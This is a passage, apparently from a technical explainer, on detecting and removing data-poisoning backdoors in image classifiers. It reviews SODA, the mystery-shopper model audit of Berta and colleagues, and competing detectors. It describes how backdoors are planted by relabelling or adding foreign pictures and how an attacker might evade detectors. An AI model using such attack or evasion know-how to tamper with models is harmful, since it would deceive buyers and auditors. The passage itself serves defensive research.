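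If origin matters, the developer also has to investigate the training labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of pictures at random, spreading their mistakes evenly over CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes. A given green car then has about a 0.56% chance of being labelled "frog", and the chance that this happens to five or more of the 30 is less than one in a million. Thirty identical mistakes therefore can't be independent slips. They could still be innocent, for example if a faulty program labelled pictures by colour. Records of who or what supplied each label would help show whether they were. If all 30 came from one contractor, the developer should recheck that contractor's other work, whatever the motive.

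### Tests for the cause

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that few studies have treated backdoor poisoning as a kind of spurious correlation, the sort of link that makes a shortcut possible. It suggests that methods for either problem could help with the other.

One useful step is to separate what the data contains from what the model uses. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, counts an attribute $a$ as spuriously correlated with a label $y$ if

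$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

in the training data. If 10% of all pictures carry the label "frog" but 80% of mostly green pictures do, greenness meets this condition. The model may still ignore it, so a second stage tests which correlations the model relies on. With the cars, a tester could change the paint from red to green in a set of photographs and leave everything else alone. If the answers change from "car" to "frog", the colour is responsible. *Securing Code Understanding* likewise reports that certain words in a program cause its models' errors and don't merely accompany them.

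A planted backdoor usually responds to many triggers besides the one the attacker used. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a newly found trigger works through the backdoor or through an unrelated weakness of the kind that adversarial examples exploit. This could help a tester decide whether two strange errors have the same cause. It couldn't show whether the backdoor was planted on purpose, because a faulty labelling program that marked the same green cars as frogs would produce the same model as an attacker who mislabelled them deliberately.

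Retraining can at least help tell whether an error came from wrong labels or from a shortcut the model learned from correctly labelled images. The developer corrects the labels on the 30 green cars, trains a new model and tests it on other green cars. If the error disappears, the wrong labels were probably necessary for it. If it remains, the model may have learned to associate green with frogs from correctly labelled frog images. The developer should train several models with each set of labels, since two single models could differ by chance. Correcting the labels also adds 30 counterexamples to the shortcut, so comparing the original models with others trained without any of the green cars would be fairer.

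## Finding and removing a semantic backdoor from the model's neurons

Correcting wrong labels and retraining requires the training data, which someone who buys a finished model may not have. In 2024, Sun and colleagues proposed SODA, a defence for such a buyer. The buyer needs the model's weights and a small set of correctly labelled pictures, which don't have to show the trigger feature. SODA checks the model for a semantic backdoor, identifies the target and victim classes, and changes some of the weights to remove the backdoor.

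### Changing one neuron at a time

A neuron is a unit of the network that outputs a single number, its activation, for each picture. Sun and colleagues reason that a model with the green-car backdoor has some neurons that respond to green and others that respond to wheels, and that together these neurons raise the score for "frog" instead of "car". The buyer doesn't know which neurons they are, and may have no picture of a green car to activate them.

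SODA therefore changes the activations directly. It adds 1 to the activation of one neuron, leaves the others alone and measures how far each class score moves, averaged over a set of clean pictures. The result is the neuron's causal attribution for that class:

$$A_{c,k} = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[y_c] - \mathbb{E}\left[y_c \mid do(h_k \to h_k + 1)\right] \right|$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, and $y_c$ is the score for class $c$. If adding 1 to a neuron's activation raises the average score for "frog" from 2.0 to 2.8, the neuron's attribution for "frog" is 0.8.

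A more familiar approach, influence estimation, measures what happens when a neuron is left out. But if a neuron that serves the backdoor is already inactive on clean pictures, leaving it out changes nothing. To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues used pictures with the trigger feature to find neurons that were unusually active on those pictures but not on clean ones. Causal attribution, calculated from clean pictures alone, picked out 90.3% of these neurons on average, compared with 63.2% for influence estimation. Causal attribution picked out 26.7% of the neurons that were unusually active only on clean pictures, compared with 76.4% for influence estimation.

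SODA normally analyses only the last layer of neurons before the output. If these neurons feed straight into the class scores, each score is a weighted sum of their activations:

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, h_k$$

Adding 1 to $h_k$ then changes $y_c$ by $w_{c,k}$, so the attribution is the absolute value of that weight. The attribution is the same for every picture, which would explain why this step works without any pictures of the trigger feature.

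Analysing earlier layers was slower and less reliable. On one green-car model, Sun and colleagues found the backdoor in 51 seconds by analysing the last layer, but failed to find it after nearly ten hours on the earliest layer they tried.

### Finding the target class

SODA's first step produces a list for each class, with one attribution per neuron. SODA then calculates the Pearson correlation between each list and the average of the other classes' lists. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. An unusually low correlation suggests that a class depends on neurons in a way the other classes don't.

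In Sun and colleagues' example of eights on a blue background labelled as threes, the correlations for the ten digits, from lowest to highest, were:

| Digit | 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

To decide whether 0.45 is unusually low, SODA uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The median correlation is 0.68. The distances from it range from 0.01 to 0.23, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 0.035. Each class's outlier index is then

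$$\text{index}_c = \frac{\left| r_c - 0.68 \right|}{1.4826 \times 0.035}$$

where $r_c$ is the correlation for class $c$. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Class 3 has an index of about 4.4, well above the threshold of 2. The next lowest correlation belongs to class 8, whose index is about 1.5. SODA therefore reports 3 as the target class.

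Sun and colleagues describe the MAD as the mean of the distances instead of their median. With the mean, class 3 would have an index of about 2.9, so the conclusion would be the same.

### Finding the victim class

SODA next looks for the class the attacker relabelled. Sun and colleagues expect the model to have linked both the trigger feature and some ordinary features of the victim class to the target class. In the example, the shape of an 8 would raise the score for "3" a little even without a blue background. SODA therefore runs clean pictures of each of the other nine digits through the model and compares their average scores for "3". Eights had the highest average, 1.67, followed by fives at 1.08. Fours had the lowest, −2.55.

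SODA correctly identified 8 as the victim class, but the evidence was weaker than for the target class. By the same formula, the outlier index is only about 1.6 for eights and about 1.3 for fives, so neither would pass a threshold of 2.

Two classes that naturally look alike can also produce high scores, but then pictures of each class should raise the score for the other. When several classes stand out, SODA discards those that show this two-way pattern. An attacker might be able to exploit this rule by choosing a target class that already resembles the victim class.

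### Changing only the responsible weights

SODA then generates pictures that are likely to set off the backdoor. It starts from a clean picture $i$ of the victim class, here an 8, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

$$f_t(i) - \lambda \|i\|_2^2$$

where $f_t(i)$ is the score for the target class. The second term is a penalty that keeps the pixel values small. Sun and colleagues generated up to 100 such pictures per model. They expect these pictures to take on the trigger feature, such as a blue background, but the process could also produce ordinary adversarial examples that don't resemble the trigger.

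Finally, SODA trains the model briefly on the generated pictures and a set of clean ones. The loss is

$$L = \ell(\text{clean and generated pictures},\ \text{correct labels}) - \alpha\, \ell(\text{generated pictures},\ \text{target class})$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards correct answers, including "8" for the altered eights. Because of the minus sign, the second term rewards the model for being a poor fit to the label "3" on those pictures. Only weights on paths through the neurons with unusually high attributions for the target class can change. The rest stay fixed to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

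In the example, attack success fell to 0%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, to 97.5%.

### Results on 21 models

Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 image classifiers, 14 with semantic backdoors and seven without. The six datasets covered small photographs, traffic signs, clothing, digits, sign-language letters and 101 kinds of object. Two of the trigger features, green cars and cars in front of striped walls, came from the 2018 federated-learning study. SODA found every backdoor, identified the right pair of classes each time and raised no false alarms. Detection took at most three minutes per model.

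Repair reduced average attack success from 97.2% to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. The worst drop was 4.9 points, in the larger of the two green-car models. That is about 490 additional errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, far more than the backdoor could have caused on a handful of green cars. A buyer might still accept the loss, because an attacker can't choose where the new errors occur.

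The success rates were probably measured on very few pictures. When Sun and colleagues tried other repair methods on the two green-car models, attack success fell by, for example, 14.29, 28.57 and 85.71 percentage points, which are multiples of one seventh. This suggests that they tested about seven green cars, though they don't report the number. The results for striped walls change by multiples of one sixth, which suggests six pictures. If none of seven green cars activates a repaired backdoor, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

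The success rate counts only green cars classified as frogs, so a repaired model could score zero and still misclassify them, for example as lorries. It also doesn't measure whether the repair stops unintended activations, such as a green lorry being classified as a frog.

### Why searches for small triggers failed

Sun and colleagues ran several existing detectors on the same models. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), designed for patch backdoors, searches for an abnormally small trigger. K-Arm (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*) makes that search faster. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) is meant to separate planted triggers from natural ones. They also tested a version of SODA that used leave-one-out influence estimation instead of causal attribution.

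| Detector | Attacked models flagged (of 14) | Right classes named | Clean models flagged (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| SODA with leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| EX-RAY, above 50% probability | 9 | Not reported | 0 |

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to pictures from all the other classes. It then compares the patch sizes using the median absolute deviation (MAD). One unusually small patch suggests a backdoor, because a small change is enough to make a backdoored model give the attacker's chosen label. The method worked well on the attacks it was designed for. In Wang and colleagues' main test, all six poisoned models had an outlier index above 3, while the clean models stayed below 2.

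This search is unsuited to green paint because it looks for a small trigger, and paint can cover most of a car. Even with artificial patches, Neural Cleanse stopped working on traffic signs once the patch was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. The search also puts the same patch in the same place on every picture, but cars vary in position and shape.

A second problem is that the green-car backdoor may work only on cars, its victim class, because the attacker relabelled only cars. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on every class, and green paint on a ship may do nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately, which for a ten-class model means 90 searches instead of ten. They also define a backdoor more narrowly, requiring someone to add the trigger to an input. They classify a wrong label on an unaltered face as ordinary poisoning,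 so their method was not designed to cover relabelled green cars.

K-Arm does search pairs of classes. It starts a search for each pair, then spends most of its time on the pairs whose triggers are shrinking fastest. It still found none of the backdoors, so allowing for a victim class isn't enough if the search also assumes a small trigger. Shen and colleagues leave large triggers for future work.

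K-Arm's false leads may come from signs that look alike. In both poisoned sign-language models, it flagged the pair numbered 12 and 13. The numbering follows the alphabet, so these are M and N, two hand shapes that differ by one finger. In the clean model it flagged G and H, which are also alike. A small patch may be enough to turn one of these signs into the other in any model, attacked or not.

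### Planted or natural: the EX-RAY test

EX-RAY starts with a trigger that another scanner has found, such as one that makes a model classify dogs as cats. If the trigger looks like a cat's nose, it may only reflect the similarity between cats and dogs, as natural backdoors in ordinary models do. If it has nothing to do with cats, someone may have planted it.

To tell these cases apart, EX-RAY finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping the activations of these neurons between a dog picture and a cat picture must make the model classify the dog as a cat and the cat as a dog. EX-RAY then finds a second set, which distinguishes dog pictures with the trigger from the same pictures without it. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ record how much each neuron belongs to the two sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural when

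$$\sum_k \min(M_{1,k}, M_{2,k}) > \beta \, \min\left(\sum_k M_{1,k},\ \sum_k M_{2,k}\right)$$

The left side measures the overlap between the sets, and the right side is a fraction $\beta$ of the size of the smaller set. A small overlap suggests that the trigger has introduced something other than the normal difference between the classes.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding EX-RAY to an existing scanner removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms, but the scanner also missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. They also report some success with "semantic" backdoors, but those attacks used edited pictures, such as one with a reflection laid over it.

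EX-RAY gave mixed results on Sun and colleagues' relabelled pictures. It assigned probabilities of 68% to 98% to all eight attacked models trained on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and clothing, and less than 42% to the clean ones. It did much worse on the other three datasets. For example, it assigned only 11% to the model that misread signs of the letter A, compared with 9% for the clean sign-language model. Sun and colleagues conclude that EX-RAY fails on these three datasets. However, 13 of the 14 attacked models scored higher than the clean model for the same dataset, so the scores may contain some information that is lost by applying a fixed threshold of 50%. It is hard to know how much, because most of the datasets have only one clean model.

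The two green-car models received some of the highest probabilities in the test, 98% and 94%. This is surprising because EX-RAY can mistake a planted trigger for a natural one when the trigger's color also helps distinguish the victim and target classes. Liu and colleagues describe this happening with a red trigger, where one of the clearest differences between the classes was whether the sign had a red or a white border. Green paint could cause the same mistake, since frogs are green more often than cars are. EX-RAY may have avoided this mistake by relying on a different part of the trigger, or the scanner may have found some other weakness in the models.

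### Other ways to remove the backdoor

Sun and colleagues also compared SODA with five methods that try to make a model safe without first naming the target class:

- Randomized smoothing adds noise to copies of an input and combines the model's answers.
- MOTH trains the model further so that turning one class into another takes a larger change to the picture.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD), from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, first trains a copy of the model on clean pictures. It then trains the original to concentrate on the same parts of each picture as the copy.
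- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, introduced, looks for neurons whose weights cause many errors when they change slightly, and removes the most sensitive ones.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), retrains only the last layer on data in which every relevant group appears equally often.

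The table averages the results over the 14 attacked models. Before repair, average attack success was 97%.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Models below 20% | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 92% | 0 | −1.7 |
| MOTH | 92% | 1 | −11.1 |
| NAD | 34% | 7 | −2.6 |
| ANP | 52% | 5 | −1.9 |
| DFR | 68% | 4 | −2.3 |
| SODA | 0% | 14 | −2.0 |

NAD and ANP had done much better on artificial triggers. In Li and colleagues' tests, NAD reduced average attack success from 99% to 7%. In Wu and Wang's tests, ANP reduced it from about 98% to 1% with only 500 clean pictures.

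ANP's results may be weaker because it relies on the backdoor having its own neurons. Wu and Wang describe such neurons as dormant on clean pictures, though small changes to their weights can make them active. A natural feature may not need separate neurons. The neurons that respond to green and to wheels also help the model recognise ordinary frogs and cars, so removing them would do more damage. The 2020 study of physical triggers by Wenger and colleagues supports this explanation, since everyday objects activated many of the same neurons as clean pictures did.

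ANP's settings may also have contributed. In four of the models, neither attack success nor accuracy changed at all, which suggests that ANP removed no neurons that mattered. A lower threshold for removal might have worked better, though it would probably have reduced accuracy more.

The clean data probably limits both NAD and DFR. The copy of the model that guides NAD starts with the same backdoor, and training it on clean pictures may do little to remove the backdoor if none of them shows a green car. DFR needs data in which the trigger group appears as often as other groups, but a buyer who already had that many correctly labelled pictures of green cars could have discovered the backdoor by testing the model on them.

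Randomized smoothing probably failed for a simpler reason, which is that a green car with some added noise is still a green car.

### Limits of the evidence

Sun and colleagues chose every trigger feature by hand, and each is easy for a person to describe. They believe SODA would work just as well on features without a name, but they didn't test any feature of that kind, such as the corner-pixel balance that Rong and colleagues used. They also tested SODA only on image classifiers.

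Another limit is that the buyer may lack the data or access that SODA needs. Sun and colleagues assumed a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. SODA also needs the model's weights, which companies don't normally provide when they offer a model only as an online service. For a buyer who has both, SODA works well even against an attacker who knows its method, because hiding the backdoor from SODA during training made the model nearly useless at its ordinary task.

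The absence of false alarms is harder to interpret. Both SODA and Neural Cleanse use an outlier index of 2 as the threshold, on the grounds that a value beyond it has at least a 95% chance of being a true outlier. But the more classes a clean model has, the more likely it is that at least one will cross the threshold by chance. If the values for a clean model were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the lower threshold, so a ten-class model would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 101-class model a 90% chance. This fits a result for Neural Cleanse, which wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition model. Chance alone would give about 29.

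SODA raised no false alarms on the seven clean models, although the same calculation gives less than a 1% chance of that result. Either the correlations it uses must contain fewer extreme values than a normal distribution would, or the software must apply a stricter rule than the published one. SODA also raised no alarms on four more clean digit models, three of them trained with too few fives. Even so, a detector that wrongly flagged 24% of clean models would clear all 11 about one time in 20.

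SODA also assumes that every backdoor has one victim class and one target class. A backdoor made from foreign pictures, such as fruit labelled "horse", has no victim class for SODA to find. Berta and colleagues later got much weaker results from SODA on backdoors of that kind. They add that an attacker might defeat SODA's search for an unusual class by planting a backdoor in every class.

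## Auditing a training service by comparing models

A buyer who runs SODA has one suspect model and some clean pictures, so the buyer can find a backdoor only if one class looks odd compared with the model's other classes. Berta and colleagues propose that a consumer protection authority compare whole models instead. The authority would act as a mystery shopper, ordering a model without identifying itself from a company that trains models for customers. It would then compare that model with models it has trained itself.

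### Clean and poisoned reference models

The authority supplies the training data and knows the full recipe, including the network design and training settings, so it can train its own model for comparison. A difference alone does not show tampering, because two honestly trained models also differ, even with the same data, due to random starting values, the order of the pictures and small numerical differences between computers. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor within this normal variation, so the authority must measure how much honestly trained models differ from one another.

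The authority trains a pool of reference models. In most of Berta and colleagues' experiments, the pool has 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones. The clean models all follow the same training recipe and differ only in the random numbers used. For each poisoned model, the authority picks a class at random and adds pictures from a foreign category to it. One CIFAR-10 model, for example, learned the class "horse" from CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures of horses and 2,500 pictures of fruit and vegetables from CIFAR-100, so a third of the pictures labelled "horse" showed fruit or vegetables.

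The authority can't know which foreign category a dishonest provider would choose, so the test has to detect backdoors that differ from the ones in the pool.

### The distance between two models

Comparing the models' parameters directly would be of little use, because two networks can behave almost identically with very different parameters. The authority instead shows both models the same pictures and compares their class scores, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two models' lists of scores for one picture, the cosine distance between them is

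$$d = 1 - \frac{\langle z_1, z_2 \rangle}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}$$

where $\langle z_1, z_2 \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching scores and $\|z\|$ is the length of a list, treated as a vector. The distance is 0 when both models score the classes in the same proportions.

Suppose a clean model with three classes gives a picture of an apple a score of 3 for "ship", 1 for "horse" and 0 for "cat". Another clean model gives 6, 2 and 0. It is more confident, but its scores are in the same proportions, so the distance between the two models is 0. A poisoned model that gives 1, 3 and 0 is at a distance of $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$ from both.

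The authority then has to combine the distances for many pictures into one number. Berta and colleagues tried the average, median, maximum and standard deviation, and found the standard deviation most reliable. This may be because a backdoored model agrees with clean models on most pictures and disagrees sharply on a few. If ten distances are all 0.1, changing one to 0.9 raises the average from 0.1 to 0.18 and the standard deviation from zero to about 0.25.

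A model's final score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool:

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{med}\left\{ d(\theta, \theta_i) : \theta_i \in M,\ \theta_i \neq \theta \right\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model under test and $M$ is the set of clean models. The score is a median, so one unusual clean model has little effect on it. The authority calls the model clean if the score is no higher than a threshold $\nu$, and poisoned otherwise.

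To set the threshold, the authority scores its own models, whose status it knows, and picks the value that gives the highest Youden's J:

$$J = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1$$

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it clears. A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that flags every model has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so its J is 0, the same as random guessing.

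To evaluate the method, Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and set the threshold using the other 27. When half the models are clean, J is twice the share of models classified correctly, minus one. A test that classifies 26 of 28 correctly therefore has a J of $2 \times 26/28 - 1 = 0.86$.

### Generating pictures that the backdoor might accept

The result also depends on which pictures the authority shows the models. CIFAR-10's test pictures include no fruit, so they could reveal a model trained to classify fruit as horses only indirectly, through any slight changes in how it scores other things. A more direct approach is to use the model under test to generate suspicious pictures for each class, which are pictures that the model assigns to the class but that differ from its normal members.

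This takes two steps. The first works on the network's features, the values in its second-to-last layer. The authority takes a training picture of a horse, records its features $h$, and searches for new features $\hat{h}$ that make the following as small as possible:

$$\gamma \cos(h, \hat{h}) - p_{\text{horse}}(\hat{h})$$

The first term is the similarity between the new features and those of the real horse, weighted by $\gamma = 0.1$. The second is the probability of "horse" the last layer would calculate from the new features. The sum is smallest for features that the model confidently classifies as a horse but that differ from the real horse's features.

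In the second step, the authority needs a picture that produces those features. Adjusting pixels one by one can produce unrealistic images, so the authority makes the picture with a small generator network, which it adjusts until the features match and the suspect model classifies the picture as a horse. It keeps a picture only if the model gives the class a probability of at least 0.5, and it collects ten pictures for each class.

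When Berta and colleagues did this with the model trained to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, the generated "horses" looked like fruit, even though the authority had not specified what the search should look for. Nothing in a clean model's training leads it to classify such pictures as horses, so the distance between clean models and the poisoned model is large.

### Results on pictures, dogs and faces

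The table gives J for four kinds of picture. The altered pictures are test pictures with small changes that increase the model's error. Imagenette contains ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, and Imagewoof contains dog breeds.

| Task and training | Test pictures | Altered pictures | Generated pictures | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
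| CIFAR-10, weaker adversarial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Imagenette, standard | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Imagenette, weaker adversarial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette, stronger adversarial | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Imagewoof, standard | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Faces, standard | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

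In adversarial training, the provider trains the model on altered pictures so that small changes no longer fool it. The weaker version allows each pixel value to change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and the stronger version by up to 8. The test separated clean and poisoned models perfectly on three of these pools. Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model, though they have no theory of why this helps.

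Each pool has only 28 models, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 0.86 and 1.00 comes from two models. Even a perfect result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy of about 90%.

The scores for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette may also be slightly inflated, because Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after trying 100 combinations of pictures, distances and ways of summarising the distances on four of the same pools. They tested the dogs and faces afterwards, so those results are a fairer test. The best scores there were 0.79 and 0.71, although those models had standard training, which had also given lower scores on CIFAR-10.

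The face models were trained to distinguish 100 people. To plant a backdoor, the experimenters added photographs of an outsider to one person's class, so that the model would identify the outsider as that person. This version has the most obvious criminal use, since it could let a stranger through a door that opens for a particular employee. The generated pictures were almost useless here, with a J of 0.07. The training pictures worked best, though they were among the weaker choices on the other tasks. An authority could use its own pool to find the best pictures for a given task, but the highest of several scores on 28 models will tend to overstate how well the test will work on another model.

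The method also worked on three other network designs. With standard training on CIFAR-10, it reached a J of 1.00 on two of them, including a vision transformer, and 0.93 on the third.

#### Providers who try to hide the backdoor

A provider who knows how the test works may try to make a poisoned model resemble a clean one. Berta and colleagues included such models in a mixed pool based on Imagenette, leaving out those whose backdoor worked less than 25% of the time. The authority used 180 reference models to judge 50 others, half of them poisoned. The generated pictures gave the best J, 0.72, which means 43 correct answers out of 50, while ordinary test pictures reached 0.48. With 28 reference models instead of 180, the generated pictures still averaged 0.68.

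A test with a J of 0.72 would not be enough to convict a provider. If its two error rates were equal, it would catch 86% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 14% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 providers planted backdoors, the authority would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 139 honest ones. It could order a second model from every flagged provider, and if the two results were independent, only 2% of honest providers would be flagged twice. It could also set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more backdoors.

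### Why SODA scored 1 in one study and 0.07 in another

Berta and colleagues ran several existing detectors on the same CIFAR-10 models. ModelDiff compares how two models' outputs change when pictures are altered. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied. DFTND compares the changes that make a model misclassify one picture with those that make it misclassify many.

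| Detector | Standard training | Weaker adversarial | Stronger adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance, test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| SCALE-UP, generated pictures | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the models with standard training, SODA was right about 15 of 28, which is no better than guessing. In Sun and colleagues' own test, its detection was perfect, which corresponds to a J of 1. Only three of the 21 models in that test combined CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the network used for the table above, but the main difference between the studies is the kind of backdoor. Sun and colleagues planted backdoors using relabelled subgroups, while Berta and colleagues used foreign pictures, which have no victim class.

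SODA's low score must come from its search for an unusual class, where a "horse" class that also contains fruit may not stand out. The missing victim class doesn't explain the score by itself, because Berta and colleagues counted only whether SODA reported a backdoor, and that result is settled before the search for a victim class begins.

The number of poisoned pictures is an unlikely explanation, because backdoors are usually harder to find when the attacker has poisoned less. The fruit and vegetables made up about 5% of the training data, while 30 green cars would be 0.06%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that the detector UNICORN was 95% accurate on a patch backdoor at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 54% accurate at 0.1%. The accuracy of another detector, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%. The same study found that backdoors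 with a single victim class were harder to detect than those that work on every class. The green cars had both a low poisoning rate and a single victim class, so they should have been difficult to detect, but SODA found them.

The two results for SODA are therefore compatible, since it may be good at finding relabelled subgroups and poor at finding foreign categories. Berta and colleagues didn't try the median-distance test on relabelled subgroups, so it is unknown whether it would detect them. Thirty green cars might change a model's answers on ordinary test pictures too little to raise the model's score, and the search for unusual "frogs" might not generate a green car.

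Berta and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor in every class, which they suspected SODA would miss. SODA's J fell from 0.64 to 0.21 on the models with stronger adversarial training and stayed about as low as before, at 0.14, on those with standard training. The median-distance test reached a J of 1.00 on both pools with every kind of picture except random pixels, so poisoning more classes made the backdoors easier for it to detect. Models also tend to assign other foreign pictures to poisoned classes, which may give a comparison between models more differences to detect.

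### How far detector scores can be compared

The median-distance test has an advantage in the table's comparison because it uses 27 reference models, about half of them with the same general kind of backdoor as the suspect. SODA and K-Arm use no such models. DFTND also relies on a preset threshold of 100, and it classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean because its highest score was 14.22. A threshold fitted to the reference models might have given a better result. ModelDiff, which did nearly as well as the median-distance test on CIFAR-10, used the same reference models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the reference models, which a buyer with a single model doesn't have.

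Such problems are common. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (simple handwritten digits), and about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Sun and colleagues and Berta and colleagues both considered such an attacker and used several datasets, which puts them ahead of many others.

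Abad and colleagues also reran 15 defences against five attacks, in more than 3,000 experiments with each defence's default settings. Results varied greatly by dataset. On ImageNet, META-SIFT, which selects clean training data, almost eliminated three of the attacks and kept accuracy at around 71%, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy was about 12%. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

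Most of these were methods for cleaning data or repairing models. A smaller test ran three detectors on ten poisoned models. The detectors found two of the attacks, including the original patch backdoor, on several types of network, but missed Narcissus, which makes faint changes to correctly labelled pictures. On average they worked slightly better on ResNet-18, the network researchers use most, than on other designs.

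These results make it risky to rank detectors from different papers, or to assume that a score on one kind of backdoor applies to another. They don't show how SODA compares with the median-distance test, because all five attacks edit the pictures. Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. Berta and colleagues treated SODA more generously by trying the settings its developers recommend for this type of network and reporting the best result. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same models, some with relabelled subgroups and some with foreign categories, and give both the same reference pool.

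### What an authority would need

The audit works only if the authority has the training data and the recipe, because it needs both to build a reference pool. It therefore can't check a service that trains on the provider's private data. This is a mild restriction for a mystery purchase, since the customer normally supplies the data and the authority can choose a task and a network on which its test works well.

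Building the pool of reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model normally. The pool has 28 models, and adversarial training makes each take roughly four times as much computation as usual, because each picture goes through three rounds of alteration before the model trains on it ($28 \times 4 = 112$). The authority trains the pool once and can reuse it for as long as the task stays secret. In Berta and colleagues' tests, enlarging the pool brought little improvement unless it was very small to begin with.

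The test would quickly become more expensive with larger models, and might also become less accurate. Reese and colleagues found that detectors that analyse a model's weights worked best on small models with a reference set, and were much less effective on large ones. The median-distance test may not have the same weakness, because it compares answers instead of weights, but Berta and colleagues tried it only on fairly small image classifiers.

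A high score can also have causes other than a backdoor. A provider might train for less time than agreed to save money, or follow the instructions carelessly, and either could move the model away from the clean ones. Berta and colleagues argue that customers are worse off in these cases too, so detecting them isn't necessarily a flaw. But a high score is only evidence that the provider departed from the recipe. The authority would need more evidence, such as generated "horses" that look like fruit, before it could allege a backdoor. Ordering a second model wouldn't settle this, because a careless provider's second model would probably score high too.

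The purchase also has to look ordinary, because a provider who suspects an inspection can train that model honestly. Berta and colleagues therefore expect the authority to buy through subcontractors, who would know the purpose of the order. Even a convincing purchase tests only one training job, so a provider who poisons only one bank's face-recognition models would pass.
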